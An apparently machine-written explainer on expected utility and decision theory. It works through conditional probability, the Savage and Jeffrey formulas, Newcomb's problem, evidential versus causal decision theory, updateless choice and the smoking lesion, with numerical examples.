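# Calculating expected utility with conditional probabilities when predictors and unrealised branches matter

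## Expected value, conditional probability and prediction

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, should choose when it is unsure what will result. The standard method scores each available action. The agent lists the possible outcomes, assigns a number to how good each would be, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest score.

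Calculating expected utility is easy once the probabilities are chosen, but choosing them can be hard because an action can bear on an outcome in more than one way. Studying for an exam raises the chance of passing it. If a good forecaster predicted someone's choice last week, the choice cannot alter the prediction, but it is still evidence of what the prediction was. A reward may also depend on what the agent would have done if a coin had landed the other way. Heads and tails are two branches, or ways an uncertain event could turn out, and only one of them happens. One natural policy for all these cases is to use the probability of each outcome given the action and everything the agent has observed. Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right probability, and the disagreement becomes apparent in cases involving forecasters and unrealised branches.

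### Outcomes, utilities and expectations

A decision problem has actions, states and outcomes. Actions ("acts" in many textbooks) are the agent's options. States are the circumstances outside the agent's control that, together with the action, determine what happens (the outcome). The description of an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with two suspects under separate interrogation. If both confess, each serves five years. If both keep silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight. A suspect who cares only about his own sentence does better by confessing, whatever his partner does. If he instead wants to keep the combined total low, the outcomes have to include his partner's sentence too, and he does better by keeping silent, whatever his partner does.

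Utility measures how much an agent values an outcome, and it need not be proportional to money. In *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum describes someone with empty pockets on a cold night who needs exactly $1 for the bus. A stranger offers either $1 or a coin flip that pays $2.02 on heads and nothing on tails. The flip is worth $1.01 on average, but if this person assigns utility 100 to $1, 102 to $2.02 and 0 to nothing, the flip has an expected utility of only 51, compared with 100 for taking the $1.

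The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as the order of the utilities. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* concerns a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which option has the highest expected utility, but other rescalings can. For simplicity, one dollar is worth one unit of utility unless an example states otherwise.

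The score is an expected value, an average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Titelbaum's example is a share that will sell for $100 after a good earnings report and $10 after a bad one. An investor who gives a good report a 40% probability should value the share at 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = $46. The share never sells for $46, but that is the average return over many such purchases, which is one reason for using expected values as a guide.

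The long-run argument for maximising expected utility is weaker for a choice that someone faces only once. For such cases decision theorists rely on representation theorems, which are proofs that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions ranks its options as if it were maximising expected utility, for some assignment of probabilities and utilities. One condition is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

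### Conditional probability and updating

Probability here means degree of belief, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that also belongs to A:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The ratio exists only if P(B) is above zero.

Suppose 50 students in a class of 100 study for an exam. Of those who study, 45 pass, and of the 50 who do not, 15 pass. For a student picked at random, the probability of having studied and passed is 0.45 and the probability of having studied is 0.5, so P(pass | study) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. Similarly, P(pass | no study) = 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. The unconditional probability of a pass is 60 out of 100, or 0.6.

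Suppose a teacher learns that the student passed and wonders whether the student studied. Before the news, the probability was 0.5, which is the prior probability. Of the 60 who passed, 45 studied, so the posterior probability, after the news, is 0.75. Moving from the prior to the posterior is called updating. The chapter *Probability* gives the general rule, which it calls "conditioning". When an agent learns that D is true, its new probability for any claim H is its old P(H | D).

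The teacher is using a later event to infer an earlier one. Passing had no effect on whether the student studied, but it is still good evidence about whether they did. The definition of conditional probability does not involve the order of events or which of them caused the other.

### Why the probability must depend on the action

Suppose that one student in this class is deciding whether to study. Passing is worth 10 to her and studying costs 2, so the outcomes have these utilities:

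| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

Studying for an exam raises the probability of passing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who mistakenly leaves this out when deciding whether to study. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study.

Conditional probabilities put it back in:

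- Study: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7
- Don't study: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3

She should study. If she uses the flat figure of 0.6 for both actions, the sums change:

- Study: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (−2) = 4
- Don't study: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

This advice is wrong, even though 0.6 is her correct probability of passing if she thinks she is as likely to study as not. If she uses the same probability q for both options, studying has an expected utility of 10q − 2 and not studying has 10q, so not studying comes out ahead by 2 whatever q is. With conditional probabilities, studying has the higher expected utility whenever it raises the chance of passing by more than 0.2, the increase needed to offset the 2 units of utility that studying takes away, and here it raises the chance by 0.6.

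### Savage's requirement and Jeffrey's formula

The flat calculation has a distinguished source. Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave expected utility theory one of its standard forms, scored an action by summing over states:

score(a) = Σ U(a and s) × P(s)

Here s runs over the states, and P(s) is the same for every action. This implies the dominance principle, which says that if one action gives a better outcome than another in every state, it gets the higher score. In the student's table, "don't study" is better in both columns, so it dominates.

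Savage knew that his formula goes wrong when the state depends on the action, and he required the agent to describe the problem with states that are independent of its actions. "Pass" and "fail" do not qualify. The student can satisfy him by replacing them with facts about how her result depends on her studying. Assuming that studying never turns a pass into a fail, three such states cover everything:

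| State | Probability | Study | Don't study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pass either way | 0.3 | 8 | 10 |
| Would pass only with study | 0.6 | 8 | 0 |
| Would fail either way | 0.1 | −2 | 0 |

If her choice has no bearing on which of these is true, Savage's formula gives 2.4 + 4.8 − 0.2 = 7 for studying and 3 for not studying, the same scores as before. The dominance argument also no longer applies, because of the middle row.

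Savage's requirement that states be independent of the agent's actions can be met by choosing different states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. The natural states are the lengths of life she might have, but smoking affects those, so Savage would have her use her body's propensity to react to smoking. People seldom think about their decisions in such terms. Savage also faces a deeper problem, because he wanted to infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences. To set up the decision table, he must already know which states the agent believes are independent of its actions.

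Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), dropped the requirement by changing one term:

score(a) = Σ U(a and s) × P(s | a)

The probability of each state now varies with the action, so the student can keep her original table. Titelbaum gives an example of Jeffrey's in which this matters. A nation is deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and knows that its rival will copy it. War has utility −100 if the nation arms and −50 if it does not; peace has utility 0 if it arms and 50 if it does not. Disarming dominates, because it has the higher utility in both war and peace. But a believer in deterrence puts the probability of war at 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms, which gives arming an expected utility of −10 and disarming −30. One can reject these probabilities, but anyone who accepts them has reason to distrust the dominance argument.

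When every state is probabilistically independent of every action, P(s | a) equals P(s), and as long as state and action together fix the outcome, Jeffrey's formula and Savage's give identical scores. Jeffrey's can also do without states altogether. Grouping together the states that lead to the same outcome, and writing e for everything the agent has observed, turns it into the conditional expected utility of an action:

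V(a | e) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a and e)

The sum now runs over outcomes o. The agent gets the same result whether it updates on e first and then conditions on a, or does both at once. Updating first divides both P(o and a and e) and P(a and e) by P(e), which cancels in their ratio.

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected to Jeffrey's definition, arguing that a person freely deciding whether to do something should not assign a probability to doing it. Without P(a), the ratio that defines P(o | a) has no denominator. This is a real worry about the foundations, but it matters less for the arithmetic. The student's scores of 7 and 3 came from the figures 0.9 and 0.3, and they stay the same however likely she thinks she is to study, provided neither option has probability zero.

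### Forecasts of a choice

A predictor is an agent or device whose earlier forecast of a choice affects the payoffs. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, in which a forecast determines whether a closed box contains a large sum of money. Robert Nozick introduced the problem to philosophers in 1969. He imagined a being that had often predicted people's choices and, as far as the chooser knew, had never been wrong.

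Let the accuracy p be the probability that the forecast is right given the agent's action, and assume it is the same for each action. Suppose 100 people choose between a left door and a right door, 50 going each way, and a predictor with p = 0.9 wrote a forecast for each of them on a slip of paper the day before. The slip reads "left" for 45 of the 50 who go left and 5 of the 50 who go right. Someone who has not yet chosen, and is equally likely to go either way, should give probability 0.5 to her slip reading "left". That probability is 0.9 given that she goes left and 0.1 given that she goes right. Her choice is evidence about what is written on the slip, just as the pass was evidence about studying, but it does not change what is written there.

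A choice can be evidence about an earlier forecast without backward causation. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor scans the chooser's brain the night before, so the forecast and the choice both result from the state of that brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simpler example of a coin with an unknown bias, where one toss landing heads is evidence that the next will too, though neither toss influences the other. A commenter on *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* points out that a bystander who saw only the choice could justifiably infer something about the forecast. If p = 0.5, the bystander would learn nothing about the forecast, because the predictor would be guessing.

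"90% accurate" can have another meaning, which affects the expected value calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the predictor's accuracy as the probability that the agent acts as forecast, given the forecast. Suppose the predictor forecasts "left" for 10 people in 100 and "right" for the other 90. If each kind of forecast is correct 90% of the time, 9 people from each group go left, so only half of the 18 people who go left were forecast to do so.

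The student's passing depended on her studying both causally and probabilistically, so any sensible reading of Savage's word "independent" ruled out her first table. With a forecast of this kind, the slip of paper is causally independent of the choice but probabilistically dependent on it. Whether it counts as an acceptable state therefore depends on which kind of independence a theory requires.

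### Policies, and three theories of choice

An action is a single thing the agent does. A policy, or plan, is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. If the student will hear tonight whether the exam is hard or easy, she has two actions but four policies: always study, never study, study only if the exam is hard, or study only if it is easy. A predictor may forecast a whole policy, including what the agent would do in response to news it never receives.

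Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should take the action with the highest conditional expected utility, V(a | e), given everything observed so far. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should evaluate each action by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the action cannot affect. Under updateless decision theory, an agent should choose the policy with the highest expected utility under the probabilities it held before any observation, and then do what that policy prescribes for what it observes.

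## Conditioning on the action in Newcomb's problem

To find the best action by conditional expected utility, the agent lists its actions and their possible outcomes. For each outcome, it finds P(o | a and e) and multiplies this by the outcome's utility. It then adds up the products for each action and compares the totals. Almost all the difficulty is in finding the probabilities. An easy check is that the probabilities for each action must sum to 1.

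An exercise in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows why it is convenient to calculate expected utility without states. Someone offers you either £10 for sure or a coin flip that pays £20 on heads and nothing on tails. Nobody will flip the coin if you take the £10, so "the coin lands heads" is an awkward state for comparing the options. Listing the outcomes of each option avoids the problem. The sure £10 is worth 10, and the flip is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10.

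### Why the grouping of possibilities doesn't matter

Often states are useful anyway. Jeffrey's formula, written with V and with e taken as given throughout, is:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(a and s)

The states must form a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Armendt (1986) points out in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* that any partition will do, as long as the conditional probabilities exist.

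To see why, take one state s and split it according to whether some further claim t is true. The value of doing a in state s is itself an average over the two parts:

V(a and s) = P(t | a and s) × V(a and s and t) + P(not t | a and s) × V(a and s and not t)

In Jeffrey's formula this gets multiplied by P(s | a). P(s | a) × P(t | a and s) equals P(s and t | a), and likewise for "not t". So the single term for s becomes the two terms the formula would have had if the agent had used the finer states from the start, and the total is unchanged. Suppose two people use different partitions. Each can split their states until both are working with the same set of overlaps. Splitting changes neither total, so the totals were equal to begin with.

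### One box or two

In Newcomb's problem, an open box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the closed box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor forecast the choice, then put the million in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty otherwise. Nobody has touched the boxes since. The agent knows all of this and cares only about the money.

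| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two-box | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Given one-boxing, the closed box is full if the forecast was right, which has probability p. Given two-boxing, it is full only if the forecast was wrong, which has probability 1 − p. So:

- V(one-box) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p
- V(two-box) = (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

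Armendt works the problem at an accuracy of 0.9, the textbook chapter at 0.95, and Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, at 0.99.

| Accuracy p | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.5005 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.95 | 950,000 | 51,000 |
| 0.99 | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The two options tie when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is good enough because $1,000 is only a thousandth of the prize. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever P(full | one-box) exceeds P(full | two-box) by more than 0.001, even if the predictor is better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other. If the open box held $900,000, the difference would have to exceed 0.9, and a predictor equally accurate for both kinds of chooser would need p above 0.95.

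The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the same problem with different states:

| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two-box | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Jeffrey's formula necessarily gives the same two values here, but two-boxing is now better in only one column of the table instead of both.

The predictor can be an ordinary person. Suppose one of the two suspects under separate interrogation cares only about his own sentence and is 80% confident that his partner will choose as he does. Confessing then has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, and silence has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4. Silence has the higher expected utility whenever the chance of a match is above two thirds, although his choice has no effect on his partner's.

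### Holding the contents fixed

A causal decision theorist objects to the conditional probabilities. By the time of the choice, the closed box is either full or empty, and nothing the agent does will change that. So she should settle on one probability q that the box is full and use it for both options:

- U(one-box) = 1,000,000q
- U(two-box) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing has an expected utility 1,000 higher than one-boxing for every q. The predictor's accuracy, p, no longer affects the comparison. Some philosophers think this can't be right when the predictor is perfect, since the choice then seems to be between a million and a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Howard Sobel defended two-boxing even in that case, because someone who one-boxes and gets the million would still have done better by taking both boxes.

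There are several ways to turn this idea into a general formula. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the thought that a person weighing a decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. Writing a □→ o for "if the agent did a, o would result", their formula is:

U(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) × V(o)

Statements like a □→ o are counterfactuals. Read this way, "If I took one box, I would get the million" is true exactly when the million is already in the box, so its probability is q.

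English doesn't require that reading. *Two-boxing is irrational* describes a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. We can truly say that if he had got up at six rather than eight, he would have gone to bed at ten rather than midnight. Here we reason backwards from the later event to the earlier one. If the Newcomb agent reasoned that way ("if I one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it"), the causal formula would give values closer to EDT's. Gibbard and Harper can stipulate, as the article allows, that their counterfactuals don't backtrack, but the case for two-boxing then depends on that stipulation being the right one for making decisions, which ordinary usage won't establish.

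Their formula also works only if there is a fact about what would result. Gallow illustrates this in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* with a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If you took it, you would lose either $99 or $100. But if it is indeterminate how the coin would land, neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. Both then get probability zero, so the formula gives the bet a value of 0, the same as refusing it.

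David Lewis's version avoids this by using dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis k is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does, and it can be stated in terms of chances. The formula is:

U(a) = Σ P(k) × V(a and k)

Under the relevant k, the coin bet has a half chance of losing $99 and a half chance of losing $100, so taking it scores −99.5. Gallow proves that Lewis's formula and Gibbard and Harper's give the same scores when it is always determinate what would result and the outcomes are described fully enough. Lewis thought that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation", which Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding too ecumenical. The choice of formula makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, which has two dependency hypotheses, one for a full box and one for an empty box.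 Two-boxing scores 1,000 more than one-boxing on both formulas.

### The term in dispute

Jeffrey's formula works for every partition, so it works for Lewis's dependency hypotheses. Setting the two side by side:

- V(a) = Σ P(k | a) × V(a and k)
- U(a) = Σ P(k) × V(a and k)

The two calculations use the same actions, hypotheses and utilities. They differ only in whether the agent weights each hypothesis by its probability given the action, P(k | a), or by its unconditional probability, P(k). Armendt thinks EDT goes wrong by using P(k | a), because it reflects a correlation between action and state that the agent knows isn't due to the action.

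With p = 0.99 and q = 0.5, the effect is enormous:

| | V | U |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Two-box | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Replacing 0.5 with 0.99 raises the value of one-boxing by 490,000, and replacing 0.5 with 0.01 lowers the value of two-boxing by the same amount. In the exam example, by contrast, the student's choice was no evidence about whether she was the kind of person who passes only with study, so P(k | a) equalled P(k), and both theories gave 7 for studying and 3 for not studying.

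The agent can't pick q arbitrarily, either. If she assigns probability r to one-boxing, then q = rp + (1 − r)(1 − p). As r approaches 1, the causal scores approach 990,000 for one-boxing and 991,000 for two-boxing. As r approaches 0, they approach 10,000 and 11,000. So the two theories assign nearly the same value to the option she is almost sure to take, but different values to the option she is going to pass up.

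The causal theorist's calculation also depends on how she describes the states, unlike Jeffrey's. In the earlier table with "forecast right" and "forecast wrong", the agent might think the forecast is 99% likely to be right whichever way she chooses. Weighting the rows by 0.99 and 0.01 for both acts then gives 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, which are EDT's figures. The causal theorist has to disallow this table because whether the forecast is right depends causally on the choice. If the box is full, one-boxing makes the forecast right and two-boxing makes it wrong.

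Both camps can use Savage's flat formula if the states are independent of the actions, and the textbook chapter frames their whole disagreement as one about what kind of independence is required. Defenders of EDT require probabilistic independence, so they can use the right/wrong table but not the full/empty one. Defenders of CDT require causal independence, which allows only the full/empty table.

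### The dominance argument

Many people find it obvious, without any formula, that you should take both boxes. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, so two-boxing dominates.

Dominance reasoning went wrong for the student and for Jeffrey's nation, but in both cases the actions affected the states. A causal theorist can say that dominance is reliable whenever the actions don't affect the states, and an evidential theorist can say that it is reliable whenever the states are probabilistically independent of the actions. Both restrictions rule out dominance reasoning in the exam and the arms race, so we can't use those examples to choose between the restrictions.

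The causal side has a further argument that I think deserves more weight than bare dominance.

A friend who helped prepare the boxes and knows what is inside would advise you to take both, whether the closed box is full or empty. If it is empty, you at least get the thousand. You already know what she would say, so it seems you should follow her advice without waiting to hear it. The textbook chapter explains why this is awkward for EDT. We normally fall back on expected utility because we don't know which option is best given all the facts. Here we do know, and EDT recommends the other option.

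An evidential theorist can agree with the friend about each case. Given that the box is full, V(two-box) is 1,001,000 and V(one-box) is 1,000,000. Given that it is empty, the values are 1,000 and 0. She rejects the inference from "better if full and better if empty" to "better", which is valid if "full" and "empty" have the same weights for both options. In her calculation, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 for one-boxing, but 0.01 and 0.99 for two-boxing. This shows that her position is consistent, but not that those weights are right, and a critic will say that using them is just a way of managing the news.

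A better reply attacks the causal theorist's version of dominance directly. Kment discusses a case of Arif Ahmed's, in which an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does. She must either raise her arm or keep it down, and each option is a bet on what they determine:

| | Past and laws ensure arm stays down | Past and laws ensure arm goes up |
|---|---|---|
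| Raise arm | 10 | −1 |
| Keep arm down | 1 | −10 |

Raising her arm is better by $9 in both columns, and she has no influence over the past or the laws. But if she raises it, she is certain to be in the right-hand column and lose $1, whereas if she keeps it down, she is certain to be in the left-hand column and win $1. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that she should keep it down, and it is hard to see the appeal of a bet she is sure to lose if she takes it. James Joyce, defending CDT in a similar case, replies that an agent whose action is already determined isn't really facing a choice. Kment doubts this, because the past might determine her action by determining that she deliberates and decides on it.

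If Ahmed's verdict is right, causal independence isn't enough to justify dominance reasoning, which weakens the simplest argument for two-boxing. But it doesn't follow that dominance reasoning fails in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may be fallible and the agent may have no view about determinism.

### Why one-boxers end up richer

The standard argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Schwarz says in *Why ain'cha rich?* that this is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed discusses at any length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Suppose 100 people one-box and 100 people two-box, and the predictor gets 99 of each group right. The one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers average $11,000. Proponents of the argument say that two-boxers would not end up poorer if two-boxing were rational.

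Two-boxers reply that the groups faced different boxes. Ninety-nine of the one-boxers had a million dollars in front of them, and only one of the two-boxers did. When the boxes had the same contents, two-boxers always did better. With a full box, they got $1,001,000 and one-boxers got $1,000,000. With an empty box, they got $1,000 and one-boxers got nothing. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a fictional two-boxer ends up arguing that the mark of rationality is the wealth people create over the long run, rather than the wealth they have.

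The textbook chapter supports the reply with an analogy. Two buttons are marked "dark" and "blonde". Pressing the one that matches your hair pays a million if you are blonde and a thousand if your hair is dark. People who press "blonde" are mostly rich, but that is no reason for dark-haired people to press it.

The analogy is less damaging to EDT than it looks. People usually know their own hair colour, so it belongs in e. Assuming that a mismatch pays nothing, pressing "blonde" is worth 0 to someone who knows she is dark, and pressing "dark" is worth 1,000, so EDT gives the sensible answer. The analogy does show that one can't infer which choice is rational from the average wealth of everyone who made it, if those people had different evidence. The Newcomb agent doesn't know whether her box is full, so she can't include that fact in e.

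Causal and evidential theorists disagree about which comparison is fair. Causal theorists compare people whose boxes had the same contents, because the contents were outside their control. Evidential theorists compare people who had the same information when they chose. *Newcomb University* points out in a note that causal theorists can excuse their poor results with one notion of which outcomes are "available" to an agent, and that their opponents can propose another notion that blocks the excuse.

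Two-boxers also complain that the game is rigged. In the dialogue in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the two-boxer protests that it isn't his fault if the predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis considered whether a predictor could rig a game against evidential theorists in the same way, by rewarding whichever choice EDT counts as irrational, and found that the story contradicts itself. Once the predictor convincingly announces a reward for people it expects to make a certain choice, that choice becomes good evidence of the reward, and so it has the higher V. The asymmetry arises because V is the average wealth given the choice when utility is money, so a contest scored by average wealth favours people who maximise V. Someone who doubts that V is the right thing to maximise has no reason to accept that scoring.

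### When an action is already a policy

Updateless choice gives the same answer as EDT in this problem. The only relevant observation is an open box with $1,000 in it and a closed box, so the only policies are "one-box on seeing this" and "two-box on seeing this".

Before the game, the agent may have been unsure that anyone would offer it to her. Let g be the probability that she gets the offer, and let c be the value of her life without it, and suppose that neither depends on her policy. Then the updateless score of a policy is:

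g × V(a | e) + (1 − g) × c

The last term is the same for both policies, and multiplying by g doesn't affect their order. With p = 0.99, the one-boxing policy is ahead by 979,000g. (If the closed box were made of glass, there would be two possible observations and four policies, and this shortcut would no longer work.)

Updateless EDT gives the same recommendation as EDT here because it also uses conditional probabilities, though it conditions on a policy rather than an action. Even without conditioning on her choice, a causal theorist has a reason to make herself a reliable one-boxer before the predictor examines her, if she can, because doing so would help cause the million to be in the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate the disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box when the time comes.

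### Mixing the two calculations

Some philosophers think neither calculation is right as it stands. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, keeps EDT's conditional probabilities but changes the values they multiply. He thinks an agent should ignore how good or bad her situation is, since she can't change it, and consider only how her options compare within it. For two options, he takes the midpoint of their values in each state and scores each option by how far it falls above or below that midpoint. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores +500 and one-boxing scores −500, whether the box is full or empty. Two-boxing therefore has the higher expected score whatever the conditional probabilities are.

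The conditional probabilities do make a difference in a case due to Andy Egan. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths, which you would like unless you are one yourself. Pressing has utility 10 if you aren't a psychopath and −100 if you are, and not pressing has utility 0. You are nearly certain that only a psychopath would press. If you think the chance that you are a psychopath is less than about 9%, the causal calculation favours pressing, which seems crazy. Wedgwood's method favours not pressing. If the probability that you are a psychopath is taken as 1 given that you press and 0 given that you don't, pressing scores −50 and not pressing scores −5.

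If the benchmark is the average over everything the agent could do, adding insane options that she would never consider can reverse the ranking of the two sensible ones. Wedgwood counts this as a serious defect and explores other benchmarks, but is not certain which is best.

Kment's proposal is to use both calculations and weight them. He thinks an agent should evaluate an action on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect, such as the past and the laws of nature. Let C be that assumption, and let D be the claim that those facts settle whether she does a. Then:

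score(a) = P(D | C) × V(a | D) + P(not D | C) × U(a | not D)

If the agent is certain that the unaffected facts settle her choice, this calculation reduces to EDT, and she should one-box in Newcomb's problem and keep her arm down in Ahmed's. If she is certain that they don't, it reduces to CDT, and she should two-box. If she is uncertain, the answer depends on her probabilities.

The scores jump awkwardly at certainty. Suppose q = 0.5 and p = 0.99, and the agent is certain that the past gives whichever choice she makes a chance of 0.9999 without settling it. One-boxing then scores 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000, and these scores stay the same however close to 1 that chance gets. If she becomes certain that the past settles her choice, they change to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment replies that we should expect this jump, because the probability that the box is full, given that one-boxing is compatible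 with the unaffected facts, jumps from 0.5 to 0.99 at the same point. This identifies the source of the jump, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts that actions should be evaluated on the assumption that they are compatible with those facts. Someone who thinks that a chance of 0.9999 and a certainty call for nearly the same decision may take the jump as a reason to reject that way of evaluating actions.

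## Which evidence belongs in the calculation

The score V(a | e) depends on both the action a and the evidence e. In Newcomb's problem, e needs little attention because the agent has seen nothing that helps her guess what the predictor did. In many other problems she has seen something relevant, and leaving it out of e can reverse the recommendation.

### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that a genetic disposition causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The idea was false, but decision theorists still use it as a thought experiment, often with a lesion in place of the gene. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that the companies assumed people who believed it would go on smoking, whereas EDT seems to imply that they should quit.

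Suppose 20% of people have the lesion. Of those, 90% smoke, and 10% of everyone else does. Cancer strikes 80% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it, whether they smoke or not. Cancer costs 1,000 units of utility and smoking is worth 10. An agent who goes by these statistics first works out how likely she is to have the lesion, given each action:

- P(smoke) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
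- P(lesion | smoke) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.692
- P(lesion | abstain) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027

The chance of cancer is then about 0.692 × 0.8 + 0.308 × 0.01 = 0.557 given that she smokes, and 0.027 × 0.8 + 0.973 × 0.01 = 0.031 given that she abstains. So:

- V(smoke) ≈ 10 − 557 = −547
- V(abstain) ≈ −31

A causal decision theorist uses the same probability of cancer for both actions. For a random member of the population, that probability is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.168, so the expected utility is −158 for smoking and −168 for abstaining. Most philosophers think CDT gets this case right, since abstaining gives up a pleasure without preventing cancer. *Egan and Agents* quotes Lewis calling the alternative "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news".

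### What the urge adds

The agent in that calculation treated herself as a random member of the population. But the lesion has to make people smoke somehow, and the obvious way is by giving them an urge to. Suppose everyone with the lesion has the urge, and so does one in eleven of the people without it. Of the people with the urge, 90% smoke, and of the people without it, 2% do. The lesion has no other influence on who smokes. In a population of 1,100, the numbers are:

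| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Urge and lesion | 198 | 22 |
| Urge, no lesion | 72 | 8 |
| No urge, no lesion | 16 | 784 |

These counts agree with all the statistics above. For example, 198 of the 286 smokers have the lesion, which is 69.2%. But among people with the urge, 198 of the 270 smokers have the lesion and so do 22 of the 30 abstainers, and both fractions are 73.3%. Once the agent knows that she has the urge, smoking tells her nothing more about the lesion. The urge, in the usual phrase, screens off the lesion from the choice. Putting the urge (or its absence) into e gives these scores:

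| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Urge | −579 | −589 |
| No urge | 0 | −10 |

Smoking is better by 10 in both rows. Abstainers as a group are healthy because 784 of the 814 never had the urge, and someone who does have it can't join those 784 by abstaining.

This reply on behalf of EDT is called the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire that the agent notices. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed it in the early 1980s. A confounder is a factor, like the lesion, that makes an action and an outcome go together although neither causes the other. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) uses "naive EDT" for the calculation from raw statistics and "sophisticated EDT" for one that holds the confounders fixed. The sophisticated version needs no new formula if the agent can observe the confounder or something that screens it off, because an agent following EDT already conditions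 on everything she has observed.

The tickle defence doesn't remove every correlation between a choice and something the choice can't affect. An exercise in the textbook chapter describes a supporter of candidate A who is deciding whether to vote. She assigns a utility of 100 to A winning, −100 to B winning and −1 to the act of voting. She thinks there is about 1 chance in 10,000 that a single vote will decide the election, so the expected benefit of her vote is roughly 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02, and under CDT she should stay at home. But she also thinks that 1–2% of A's supporters will make the same decision as she does, for the same reasons. If her voting is evidence of enough extra votes to raise A's chances by more than 0.005, she should vote under EDT.

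Even when an agent knows all her reasons, her choice can still be correlated with those of other agents, because she doesn't yet know what her reasons will lead her to choose. Learning what she chooses then gives her evidence about the others. The same is true of a Newcomb predictor who forecasts how her deliberation will end. If the predictor relied only on something she could observe about herself, such as her eye colour, her choice would give her no further evidence about the closed box, and under EDT she should take both boxes.

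### Agents who don't know their own motives

A lesion could also influence people without their noticing. Then the agent has no urge to include in e, and her expected utilities are again −547 and −31. Lewis made this objection in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). He was willing to grant that the problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But we also want to know what someone with less self-knowledge should do, and smoking is just as harmless for her.

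How much this matters depends on whether the agent knows its own utility function. Fallenstein was uneasy about using the smoking lesion against EDT because an AI system would know its utility function, and so would know whether it valued "smoking". If it updated on that, it would choose correctly. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* presents a variant meant to avoid an objection to the classic case. In this variant, the agent acts on a utility function it can't inspect. CDT handles it correctly, but even updateless EDT doesn't.

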